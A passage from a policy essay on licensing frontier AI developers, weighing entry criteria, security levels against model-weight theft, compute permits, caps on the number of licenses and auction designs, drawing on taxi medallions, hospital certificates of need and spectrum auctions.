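The least demanding requirement is a plan. *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for approving new types of aircraft, would require a "Training Authorization" before any run above a large compute threshold. The developer would submit details of the model, a training timeline and estimates of how its capabilities would progress, and the regulator would need verification that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. ControlAI would also require applicants to provide procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. A newcomer can write such a plan about as well as an incumbent, and can borrow from the safety frameworks that the leading developers publish, but a well-written plan proves little.

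Evaluations are stronger evidence, where they exist. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. OpenAI's framework from the same month has a similar list. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. When a criterion has no agreed test, officials have to rely on their own judgment, and good firms may not apply because they are too unsure of the result.

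ControlAI's scheme has no test of staff competence or financial soundness, although bank regulators would consider both basic. A test of staff competence could help newcomers, because employees bring their experience with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and on its first day they would have passed any reasonable test of personal competence, but the company would have failed any test of its history. A university might have the necessary researchers but lack people who have run a secure data center.

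A regulator might examine a developer's finances because a bankrupt developer may stop guarding its models, or sell them to someone who won't guard them. But investors may not commit billions until the developer has a license, and the regulator may not grant the license until the developer has the money. The regulator could solve this by accepting funding commitments that take effect when the license does. It could also ask for a smaller sum in a protected account, enough to keep the models secure for a year or two after the developer fails.

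Liability cover raises a similar problem. Suppose a law required insurance for a loss of $1 billion, the figure for damage in Anthropic's draft bill. If an insurer put the chance of that loss at 1 percent a year, the premium would have to be at least $10 million a year. Insurers have almost no record of frontier AI accidents to work from, so they would probably charge much more, especially to a developer with no history. An incumbent could pledge its own assets instead. A compulsory pool, in which all licensees share the cost of large accidents in proportion to their size, would reduce the newcomer's disadvantage, but careful firms would then help pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

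### Proving that an untrained model will be safe

An applicant for a training license has no model to test yet, and nobody can deduce from the plans exactly what the model will be able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some capabilities may be indeterminate until training ends, and possibly afterwards.

*Certified Safe* deals with this by separating permission to train from permission to release. Permission to train depends on the forecasts and on the precautions around the run. During supervised training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer designs an experiment for each, which it then runs on the finished model. The scheme also favors estimating capabilities at checkpoints, the saved intermediate versions of a model, to learn whether progress is predictable enough to manage. At the start, then, the applicant would have to show that it could notice danger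 and stop, which is much more reasonable to ask for than proof of safety.

Forecasts favor incumbents only in part. Developers usually make them by training a series of small models and extending the trend to the large one, and Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Magic's figures suggest that a start-up could produce a decent series for a few million dollars. It would have more trouble forecasting the effect of reinforcement learning because, unlike an incumbent, it has no past forecasts to compare with finished models.

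A requirement of past experience would be more harmful. If nobody could train a serious model without a license, and nobody could get a license without having trained one, no newcomer could join the first licensees. How far newcomers could get without a license depends on how the threshold is defined. If it were set at 10²⁶ FLOP, they could gain experience at 10²⁵, with more capable models each year. If it were a fixed level of capability, training models below it would keep getting cheaper, but those models would never be close to the frontier. The regulator could accept other evidence of experience, such as the track records of senior staff or supervised work at an existing licensee.

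Staged licenses are a better answer, and some bank regulators use a version of them for new banks. A first license might allow training runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP, with tight limits on who may use the model. After a period without serious incidents, the developer could train with ten times as much compute.

The length of each stage matters a great deal because the leaders' training runs keep growing. Suppose a newcomer starts with a hundredth of the leaders' compute and may increase its runs tenfold each year, while the leaders' runs grow fivefold. The gap halves each year, so the newcomer needs more than six and a half years to catch up. If each stage lasts six months instead, it needs about a year and a half. This assumes the newcomer can pay for the larger runs, and better methods could shorten either wait. Year-long stages might therefore keep a good applicant behind for most of a decade,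 even if the regulator thought them generous. The regulator could avoid some of this delay by letting a developer skip a stage if an outside team tests its security and its ability to halt a run.

### Security levels

Toner and Fist judged in 2023 that rules against model theft were closer to ready than rules on testing or licensing. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fit on a few disks, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. In RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. A summary with the same title by Irregular, a firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking.

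| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable agencies, with the model as a top priority | Up to $1 billion |

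SL1 and SL2 amount to basic and good corporate security practice respectively, such as encryption, prompt software updates and strong login checks. At SL3 the developer keeps the weights in a few closely monitored places, gives fewer people access to them, and runs a program to detect disloyal staff. SL4 and SL5 involve isolated networks, inspected hardware and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy it.

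SL5, the top security level, is still partly a research project. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a detailed standard whose first revision was published in May, claims only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach it. A law that required SL5 now might leave nobody eligible, including the incumbents, unless it gave them time to comply. Newcomers would need the same grace period, starting from the day they apply.

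In July 2026 RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the scheme to the know-how behind the models. It lists 44 ways training methods could leak and proposes five further levels of protection. Some insights can escape through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A license that required the higher levels would be very awkward for a university, where researchers make their careers by publishing their methods and visitors come and go. It would also make it harder for followers to catch up by slowing the spread of ideas, which is partly the purpose.

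Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, notes that developers' actual levels are not public, and no leading developer appears to have released an independent assessment against RAND's scale by December 2026. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's levels as targets for models with particular capabilities, which is not a claim to have reached them. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, for one of its models in May 2025, but that standard belongs to Anthropic's own scale. A licensing office would have to inspect the incumbents as thoroughly as the applicants. If it took the incumbents' word, the criterion would become a barrier to entry even by Stigler's narrow definition, because only newcomers would bear the cost of proving their security.

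### Who could afford to comply

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what each security level costs a developer, as RAND's budgets are for the attackers. To illustrate how the burden falls, suppose the required security costs $200 million a year for a developer of any size.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The rule would add half a percent to the company's spending today, but it would have added 46 percent in 2023.

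| Developer | Yearly spending on AI | Cost of a $200 million rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2026 | About $40 billion | 0.5% |
| A firm at Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger | $1 billion | 20% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $433 million | 46% |
| A well-funded university laboratory | $50 million | 400% |

Some security costs rise with a company's size, since a larger company has more buildings and employees to protect. But isolating a network or designing an inspection program costs about the same for one model as for ten. A company as promising as Anthropic was in 2023 could perhaps have raised the extra money, though its investors would have had to provide it years before the company earned the revenue that now makes the expense trivial.

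Shared secure facilities would reduce the problem. A government or a neutral company could build one data center to the required level and rent space to several developers. Suppose $160 million of the $200 million pays for the building and its network, and $40 million for each developer's own staff and devices. If eight tenants split the building equally, each would pay $20 million for it and $60 million in all. The burden would fall from 46 percent to 14 percent for a developer the size of Anthropic in 2023, and from 400 percent to 120 percent for the university laboratory, which still could not afford it. Even if it paid no rent, the laboratory would need $40 million for its own staff and devices.

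Each tenant keeps those costs because a secure building cannot stop an engineer from describing a training method to someone outside. Sharing also creates risks. Eight models in one place are a more attractive target than one, and the tenants are competitors who will want protection from each other. If an established developer owns the building, it could learn when its rivals are training and how much computation they use. A shared facility therefore looks most useful for middle-sized firms, provided the operator trains no models itself and must accept any licensed tenant. Universities would also need a subsidy, which is a matter for public computing programs.

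Government-supplied testing is easier to arrange but saves less money. The Institute for Security and Technology describes required audits and tests as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. It suggests that with only about five leading laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If the government also pays for the testing, a newcomer avoids a bill that would be the same for small and large firms.

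If the government recovers the agency's costs through fees, as in ControlAI's scheme, the type of fee affects how much smaller firms pay. Suppose the agency costs $100 million a year and there are five licensees. Equal fees would be $20 million each. If the five together spent $100 billion on compute, a fee of 0.1 percent of that spending would raise the same total, and a firm that spent $1 billion would pay only $1 million. But the agency would then depend on its largest licensees for most of its income.

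Free testing would not help a newcomer that had to wait a year for it. An agency with a few dozen specialists might test incumbents' models first because hundreds of millions of people use them. The law could reserve some of the testers' time for first-time applicants, or let them use an approved private tester at public expense if the agency missed a deadline. Shared facilities would address a larger cost than free public testing would, but a government could start the testing sooner because CAISI already tests models.

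### Whether an open model could qualify

Some developers release their weights for anyone to download, which makes RAND's security levels irrelevant to those models because nobody needs to steal the weights. If the license required developers to protect the weights for as long as they existed, publishing them would be illegal even if the model were harmless.

A legislature could avoid this by requiring security only until the regulator approves an open release. The approval test would then have to assume that users will try to make the model dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, took this approach. LawAI explains that its definition of a risky model included any that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, regardless of the safeguards the developer had added. An applicant could show that its model stayed below the danger threshold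 even after a skilled team had removed the safeguards and retrained it on harmful material. Many models behind the frontier would presumably pass, but the most capable ones probably would not if they are dangerous enough to justify licensing.

ControlAI's shutdown requirement is harder for an open model to meet, because a developer cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers. An open model could satisfy it only if the regulator were confident that it would never need to recall the model. Amodei similarly wants a government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it.

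An open release becomes easier to justify as a model ages. If the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, many developers will be able to match an exceptional model two years after its release, so publishing it then adds less danger. A license might allow open release after a fixed delay if the model passes a new test. That would still hurt a newcomer that planned to win users by giving away its best model immediately.

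Newcomers also build on models that others have published, so the license trigger needs a rule for modified models. The final version of SB 1047 covered a modified model only if the developer started from a covered model, used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to adapt it, and spent more than $10 million on that adaptation. A start-up could do a lot under those limits. But if licensed developers stopped publishing strong models, start-ups would have fewer strong models to build on and would have to pay for more of the training themselves.

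## Limiting the number of licenses

If the law capped the number of licenses, a newcomer could meet every entry criterion and still have to wait for a vacancy. High costs can also keep newcomers out, so a capped market can look the same from outside as an uncapped one. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that competing with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would take tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and they already call the market for the most advanced models an oligopoly, a market with few sellers. If training became cheaper, new firms could enter that market unless a cap kept them out. A government could find out whether a cap makes any difference by letting holders sell their licenses, because a license that nobody will pay for isn't scarce.

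No published proposal for licensing frontier AI appears to specify a number of licensees. ControlAI's proposal sets a compute threshold for its training license but doesn't cap the number of licenses. The closest thing to a specific number comes from a disputed anecdote. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in 2024 that Biden administration officials had described AI as a game of "two or three big companies working closely with the government", which would shield them from competition. The conservative Media Research Center (2026) repeated the story during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who also met the officials, said he had heard "never anything like that", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*.

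Researchers have also considered a cap of one license. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. It leans against the idea because a single project would hold too much power, but it calls the overall answer very unclear.

### The safety case for fewer developers

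A small number of developers is easier to inspect, because officials can get to know each company and visit often, but the amount of work depends more on the number of training runs than on the number of companies. Three licensees with ten runs a year each would create more work than ten licensees with two each. Fees from additional licensees could also pay for more inspectors. At the earlier example's $20 million per licensee, five more would bring in $100 million a year. Hiring experienced inspectors takes time even with enough money, so a short freeze on new licenses while the agency hires is easier to defend than a permanent cap. A cap would also deprive the agency of some unpaid help, because rival developers, as Forethought points out, have both the expertise and the incentive to expose each other's malpractice.

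Fewer developers also means fewer sets of weights to steal. If each developer has a 5 percent chance of a theft in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 14 percent with three developers and 40 percent with ten. Better security could achieve about the same reduction by lowering the risk for each of the ten developers to 1.5 percent. Forethought expects a single project to have stronger security than several, but also to provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, increase with the size of a project, regardless of how many projects there are. If the risk for each of the three developers rose to about 16 percent, a theft would be as likely as with ten developers at 5 percent.

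A cap also protects a careless incumbent from a careful entrant. Suppose three licensees have yearly theft risks of 2, 5 and 15 percent, so the chance of at least one theft in a year is 21 percent. Adding a newcomer with a 2 percent risk would raise that to 22 percent, but replacing the worst licensee with the newcomer would cut it to 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a regulator should worry more about the worst licensee than about a fourth one.

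The remaining argument for a limit is that rivals race and cut corners on safety to finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in 2013 and found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Forethought counters that teams inside a single project could also race each other, and that regulation could restrain a race between companies. It adds that competition also encourages companies to publish safety research and develop systems that customers trust.

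A national cap would not bind foreign developers. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead over China and be able to slow down later. But China might respond by pooling its own, and Forethought cannot tell which effect would be larger. Racing between developers is still the best reason to limit the number of licenses, because better inspection would not remove the pressure to be first. But a speed limit on training would address that pressure more directly and would also restrain the incumbents.

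Having few developers also creates a security risk. The 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* warns that when thousands of applications run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them.

### What a scarce license is worth

A cap that keeps out qualified firms gives each licensee a scarcity rent, the extra profit it earns only because others cannot enter. Schmalensee's model of entry, scaled as before so that an unchallenged monopolist earns $25 billion, illustrates how large this rent can be. If entry costs each developer $3 billion, four firms enter when there is no cap. A fifth would earn only $2.8 billion, less than its entry cost.

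| Cap | Profit per firm after entry cost | Scarcity rent per license | Price compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | None | Same |
| Three | $3.3 billion | $2.3 billion | 25% higher |
| Two | $8.1 billion | $7.1 billion | 67% higher |

If the government raised the cap from two licenses to three, each incumbent would lose $4.9 billion and the newcomer would gain $3.3 billion. Either incumbent would therefore pay more to keep the newcomer out than the newcomer would pay to get in. This is why holders of scarce licenses fight hard to keep the cap.

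The same model provides a reasonable argument for a cap. Two firms produce about $2 billion more in total benefit than four, because the other two would each spend $3 billion to develop a product that already exists. But customers would be almost $10 billion worse off with two firms. The result also depends on assuming that all the products are identical and that nobody invents anything, which doesn't describe AI well.

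### Taxis and hospitals

New York's taxi medallions show how a cap can outlast the conditions that produced it. The number of cabs fell in the decades after 1937, even though the city's population grew by about 12 percent (Mercatus Center). At a city auction in 2013, a pair of medallions for wheelchair-accessible cabs sold for $2.5 million, compared with a top bid of about $1.3 million in 2008 (ABC11, *2 New York City taxi medallions fetch $2.5 million at auction*).

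Uber and Lyft then let passengers order rides from drivers who had no medallion. By November 2014 the price of a medallion had fallen 17 percent from a high of over $1 million, according to WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014). Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities* reports that by 2016 prices had fallen roughly 50 percent in New York and 80 percent in Chicago, and finds that they were lower when more people were using the apps. The New York average was lowest in May 2021, at $79,106, according to Daus's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. It has not recovered much since, reaching about $115,000 according to AutoMarketplace's *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (2025).

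Industry leaders also caused much of the damage by driving up medallion prices for more than a decade, according to Rosenthal's investigation for the New York Times. One driver made about $30,000 in the year he signed a contract that, without his knowing, required him to pay $1.7 million.

By then, earlier owners had collected most of the scarcity rent by selling. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. A late buyer pays for the expected rent up front, earns only an ordinary return, and faces ruin if the government lifts the cap. A company that bought an AI licensee at a high price would be in the same position, and its objection to raising the cap would be partly fair.

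Medallion owners fought new competition long before the crash. They sued to stop a state plan for green cabs, which could pick up passengers outside the busiest parts of Manhattan without a medallion, and lost in the state's highest court in 2013. The city also had a financial reason to keep medallions scarce. ABC11 reported that the city planned to auction about 2,000 more over three years, which would have raised about $2 billion at a million dollars each.

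Hospitals in many American states face a softer cap. They need a certificate of need before building a new facility or buying certain expensive equipment, which means persuading officials that the community needs it. Existing hospitals can often object to a rival's application. Congress pushed states to adopt these laws in 1974, partly to prevent wasteful duplication. It dropped the requirement in the 1980s, but most states kept their laws.

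The evidence on quality is mixed. Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues found in 2002 that Medicare patients' odds of dying after heart bypass surgery were about a fifth higher in states that did not require approval for new heart surgery programs, where the average hospital performed far fewer of these operations. Supporters of an AI cap could reasonably cite this as evidence that concentration builds skill, though the two groups of states may differ in other ways. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad studied Pennsylvania after it dropped its approval requirement in 1996. New heart surgery programs opened and more patients went to the better surgeons, and the benefits roughly equaled the cost of the extra programs. Good safety teams could move to new AI developers much as good surgeons could move to new hospitals, so keeping newcomers out is not the only way to use scarce skill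 well.

### Substitutes outside the cap

The medallion law lost much of its force because it covered only cabs that passengers hailed in the street, not cars they ordered by phone. A cap on American frontier developers would similarly leave out foreign models, open-weight models, and models just below the license threshold. If these were nearly as good, licensees could not charge much more than before, so the scarcity rent would be small. Taxi passengers welcomed the alternatives, but a safety regulator would not, because work would move to developers it could not inspect.

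Falling costs would speed this up. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open models of 2023, could be trained for less than $1 million on 384 chips. It concluded that restricting who may train would gain a few years at most. Restrictions can also make the developers they exclude more inventive. Bornstein and Bedi think American limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek toward more efficient designs, including models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. That helped DeepSeek catch up with better-equipped rivals at a fraction of the cost.

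Licensees would then have a reason to ask for the cap to cover more of their competitors. New York paused most new licenses for app-based and other for-hire cars in 2018, after years of losses for medallion owners. The AI equivalent might be a ban on hosting foreign models in American data centers. That ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on cars, because a model is a file that users can copy.

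### Capping computing power instead of companies

A government that mainly fears the speed or scale of AI could limit computing power without limiting the number of developers. The main proposals of this kind differ in what they limit.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who gets the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Computation used to train and run AI | Any developer, up to the limit |
| Plan A | Total production of AI hardware and robots | The highest bidders, who may trade |
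| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used to run models for customers | Existing large users, free of charge, who may trade |

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on computation, which governments would enforce through law and security features in chips. A cap on training computation would help followers because the leaders could not exceed it. If the leaders could not advance, the newcomer in the earlier example of staged licenses would catch up in two years instead of more than six and a half.

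Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that recommends how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want to slow research and spread power across more companies and countries. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, Kokotajlo argued against an AI monopoly or oligopoly and for letting other developers catch up.

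Under the plan, the participating countries would confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap their production of robots and computing hardware. Companies would buy permits to build either, and could resell them. The state would pay the permit revenue to citizens as a dividend. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that this amounts to a tax on computing hardware and robots combined with a basic income. It would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies would pay before they built anything. But they conclude that ownership would stay with a narrow group and only the proceeds would be shared more widely. A newcomer could at least rent hardware without buying a permit to build it.

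Bornstein and Bedi deliberately leave training out of their scheme because they think a cap on it would be harsh and would damage research. They would limit inference, the computation that a finished model uses to answer its users, so their allowances would not work as a license to train. Each large company would receive free allowances according to the formula:

A = O × B × C

Here O is the amount of computation the company performs, B is a benchmark for the power each operation should need, and C is an adjustment the regulator can make for each company. A company that needs less power than the benchmark has allowances left over to sell. This formula sets no fixed total, despite the name "cap-and-trade", because a company that computes more gets more allowances.

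### Whether newcomers would get the permits

The formula gives large companies more allowances to sell, although Bornstein and Bedi expect small, efficient companies to survive their early years partly by selling spare ones. Suppose one company performs 1,000 units of computation and another performs 10, and both need 20 percent less power than the benchmark. The large company can sell 200 units' worth of allowances and the small one only 2. A company that has not launched yet performs no computation for customers, so it gets no allowances. The regulator could correct this by setting a higher C for newcomers; Bornstein and Bedi already suggest a lower C for companies that behave like monopolists.

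Free permits might not lead newcomers to compute more, either. In the paper's model, a company's best amount of computation is:

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

In this formula, a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of a permit for it, and k describes how quickly extra computation improves the model's performance. The formula does not include the number of free permits, because a company that receives more of them sells more or buys fewer. For a newcomer, free permits would work like a cash grant, which would help if it was short of money but would not guarantee it a place at the frontier.

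The largest companies could certainly outbid a start-up, but they would find it harder to keep one out with compute permits than with a cap on licenses. If there are three licenses, an incumbent can shut out a newcomer by buying the only spare one. If there are a million compute permits and the newcomer needs 10,000, the incumbent has to outbid it again and again, and pay for permits the incumbent may not use. The newcomer can also start with a few permits and buy more as it grows. An unusually efficient company could afford to pay more per permit than its rivals, since it would get more from each one.

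Tradable compute permits would probably be better for newcomers than a cap on licenses, provided the law stopped companies from hoarding permits. A rule that no company may hold more than 20 percent of the permits would leave room for at least five companies. Unused permits could expire after a year. The holding limit would have to count permits held by subsidiaries and close partners, or a large company could spread its purchases among them.

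### Rules that could loosen a cap

If a legislature did cap the number of licenses, it could require the regulator to review the cap at fixed intervals. New York does this with its pause on for-hire vehicle licenses, but the example is not very encouraging, because the city was still reviewing the pause more than seven years after it began. The latest report by the city's taxi regulator (NYC TLC, 2026) covers drivers' earnings, among other things, which is reasonable because the policy is meant partly to protect their pay. But if a review of AI licenses considered the licensees' profits, the regulator would have a reason to keep newcomers out. It would be better to raise the cap by one license a year unless the regulator published a safety reason not to.

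The law could also tie the number of licenses to the number of training runs the agency can inspect. If the agency can inspect 30 runs a year and the average licensee conducts three, there is room for ten licensees. A newcomer's fee could pay for three more inspections, so that the cap grew with demand. But if five incumbents each went from three runs to six, they would use up all 30 inspections. The agency would have to reserve some inspections for newcomers, or charge incumbents enough for additional runs to pay for more inspectors. Otherwise incumbents could keep newcomers out by training more, or by lobbying for a small agency budget.

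Mergers harm competition more under a cap because no new firm can replace the one that disappears. If two of five equal licensees merged, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would rise from 2,000 to 2,800. The merged company should therefore have to give up one of its two licenses, which the regulator could then offer to a newcomer. The rule would also need to cover deals that fall short of a merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own large models, and paid to use its technology without buying the company. If Inflection had held one of five licenses, it would have kept the license after losing most of the people who could use it.

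## Choosing among applicants: prior use, merit, lottery or auction

If a government caps the number of licenses and more developers qualify than the cap allows, it has to turn some of them away. It could choose among them in four ways:

- Grandfathering gives licenses automatically to firms already active when the regime begins. It rewards an early start, and newcomers get nothing.
- In a comparative merit hearing, which telecom regulators call a beauty contest, officials weigh the applicants' plans against each other. This favors applicants with a long record and persuasive lawyers.
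- A lottery picks winners at random from everyone eligible. It favors nobody, unless an applicant can enter many times.
- An auction sells the licenses to the highest bidders, who are usually the firms that expect to make the most money from them. That includes any money a firm makes because a rival did not get a license.

The United States has tried prior use, merit, lotteries and auctions to allocate the radio spectrum, the frequencies that broadcasters and phones use. European auctions of phone licenses show what can happen when newcomers bid against incumbents.

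### Radio licenses in the United States

In the early 1920s the US Secretary of Commerce gave a broadcasting license to everyone who applied, restricting only the frequency, place and hours. A court ruled in 1926 that the secretary had no power to impose even those limits, and the airwaves became chaotic. The next year Congress created a commission to assign licenses in the public interest. When several applicants wanted the same frequency, the commission held hearings to choose among them, as did its successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

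*Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, describes critics' objections to the hearings, which often took months or years and could be decided by trivial differences between applicants or by political favoritism. When several applicants made equally good claims, the public interest standard gave officials no way to choose between them. An AI regulator comparing five developers with similar security and shutdown plans would be in the same position.

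In 1982 Congress let the FCC use lotteries, on the theory that any applicant who met the minimum requirements was suitable. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular telephone licenses. Many winners never intended to run a phone company and quickly sold their licenses, some for tens of millions of dollars. The FCC had reserved one of the two cellular licenses in each area for local telephone companies, a form of grandfathering.

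Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994. Ten nationwide paging licenses sold for $617 million, far more than most people had expected. By January 1997 winning bids totaled more than $20 billion, although the Treasury had collected only $8 billion by the end of 1996.

Auctions were also faster. The FCC told Congress in 1997 that the average time from application to award was 720 days with hearings, 412 with lotteries and 233 with auctions, according to RCR Wireless's *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The FCC was evaluating its own program, but the difference is large. For the earlier example of an applicant with an even chance at a $10 billion license, cutting the wait from 720 days to 233 would be worth almost $0.8 billion. A safety review would take up some of that time under any of the four methods.

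### Why a monopolist can outbid a newcomer

The main danger of an auction is that an incumbent may buy a license just to keep it from someone else. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why in 1982. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, and the government offers one more license. If a newcomer buys it, competition will leave each firm earning 35. The newcomer will therefore pay at most 35, while the monopolist will pay up to 65 to avoid losing that much profit. In an open auction the newcomer drops out at 35, so the monopolist pays about 35, leaves the license unused and keeps about 65.

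The monopolist wins even if it is no better at developing AI than the newcomer, because two competing firms earn less in total than one monopolist, in this case 70 instead of 100. If the newcomer's product were so distinctive that each firm could earn 55, the newcomer would bid up to 55 and the monopolist only up to 45.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that their result, which is about patents, depends on an unstated assumption that the winner cannot sell the patent. If it can, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race to the patent. But one firm still ends up with the whole market, because the two can share 100 if one leaves and only 70 if they compete. Letting AI licensees sell their licenses could therefore move a license to a more capable firm without adding a competitor. It would also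 make entry less risky, because a failed newcomer could recover some of its money. A reasonable compromise would be to allow sales only to other newcomers that meet the entry criteria.

A badly written auction rule can give one bidder a monopoly even if other licenses are for sale. *The Biggest Auction Ever* (Binmore and Klemperer, 2002) describes how the Turkish government sold two phone licenses, one after the other, and set the minimum price of the second at the price paid for the first. One company bid more for the first license than it could have been worth with a rival holding the second. Nobody would pay that much for the second license, so it went unsold. In the example above, a firm that paid 50 for the first license would deter a rival that could earn only 35, and would make a net profit of 50, more than the 35 it would earn with a free license and a competitor.

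### When there are several incumbents

Frontier AI has several leading developers, so the monopoly example exaggerates the danger. Suppose four firms earn 20 each, and a fifth competitor would cut everyone's profit to 14. An incumbent that buys the fifth license and shelves it keeps its profit at 20 instead of 14, a gain of 6. The newcomer would gain 14 from the license, so it can outbid the incumbent.

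But shelving the license saves each of the four incumbents 6, or 24 in total. If they bid jointly, they can beat the newcomer by offering slightly more than 14. Each then pays about 3.5 to avoid losing 6, which leaves it about 2.5 better off.

More generally, suppose there are n equal incumbents, and a newcomer would reduce each firm's profit from a to b. One incumbent gains a − b by keeping the newcomer out, and the newcomer gains b by getting in. The incumbents can profitably outbid the newcomer together if:

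n(a − b) > b, which is the same as na > (n + 1)b

So a joint bid pays whenever entry would reduce the industry's total profit. In this example, total profit would fall from 80 to 70.

If the incumbents can't cooperate, each would prefer that another pay to keep the newcomer out. Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2004) model this problem in *License Auctions and Market Structure*. Their model also includes what a new license is worth to an incumbent when no newcomer threatens to enter. Suppose that value is 10, because the license would let the incumbent run a second line of models. The incumbent would then pay up to 16, while the newcomer would pay up to 14. But an incumbent that buys at 14 pays 4 more than the second line is worth, and the other three are protected for free. With these numbers, their formula implies that each incumbent makes a blocking bid about 22 percent of the time, and the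 newcomer gets the license about 37 percent of the time.

Selling more licenses can make it harder for a newcomer to get in. If the government offered four at once, each incumbent could buy one at 14, and the newcomer would get nothing. The incumbents would no longer wait for one another to act, because each would pay its share of the cost of keeping the newcomer out. Reserving one license for newcomers would guarantee that one got in, as long as one was willing to bid. Selling licenses one at a time may also help. *Auctions of Licences and Market Structure* (Rodriguez 1997) finds that newcomers buy licenses at every stage of such a sale if there were several incumbents at the start, but that a single incumbent may keep them all out.

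These numbers are a strong reason to ban joint bids. Bidding alone, each of the four incumbents would gain only 6 from buying a license and leaving it unused, which is too little to outbid a newcomer that would earn 14. A ban on holding a second license is also needed, because a large incumbent that stood to lose 16 from a fifth competitor could outbid the newcomer by itself. This is a realistic worry for AI, because the leading developers differ greatly in size.

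Like the holding limit on compute permits, both bans would have to cover subsidiaries, partners and large minority shareholders. Microsoft owns a substantial share of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, so a bid from any of them could serve a developer that already had a license. Britain faced the same problem when it sold phone licenses in 2000, because BT and Securicor jointly owned Cellnet, an incumbent. Binmore and Klemperer, who led the economists advising the government, planned a preliminary auction to decide which of several linked companies could bid. BT bought Securicor's share before the sale, so the government didn't need the preliminary auction.

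The bans would also have to continue after the auction. In the example, the four incumbents would still pay up to 24 to remove the newcomer once it had entered, and the newcomer would accept anything above 14. A law that stopped the incumbents from outbidding a newcomer but let them buy it a year later would therefore achieve very little.

### Newcomers in the European phone auctions

Britain's auction was for third-generation (3G) phone licenses, which allowed fast mobile internet. The government's engineers at first thought there was room for only four licenses, and there were already four incumbents. Binmore and Klemperer worried that no newcomer would bother to bid, since the incumbents already had masts, customers and well-known brands. In an ordinary rising auction, an incumbent can top every offer until the newcomer gives up. Pacific Bell had announced that it would do this in Los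 Angeles, and it got its license cheaply.

Their solution, which they called an Anglo-Dutch auction, was to let the price rise until five bidders were left for the four licenses, then have those five submit sealed final offers. Because the offers are sealed, an incumbent cannot see how much it has to beat, which gives a newcomer a better chance. The incumbents fiercely opposed the design, and one major bidder hired two Nobel laureates to find arguments against it.

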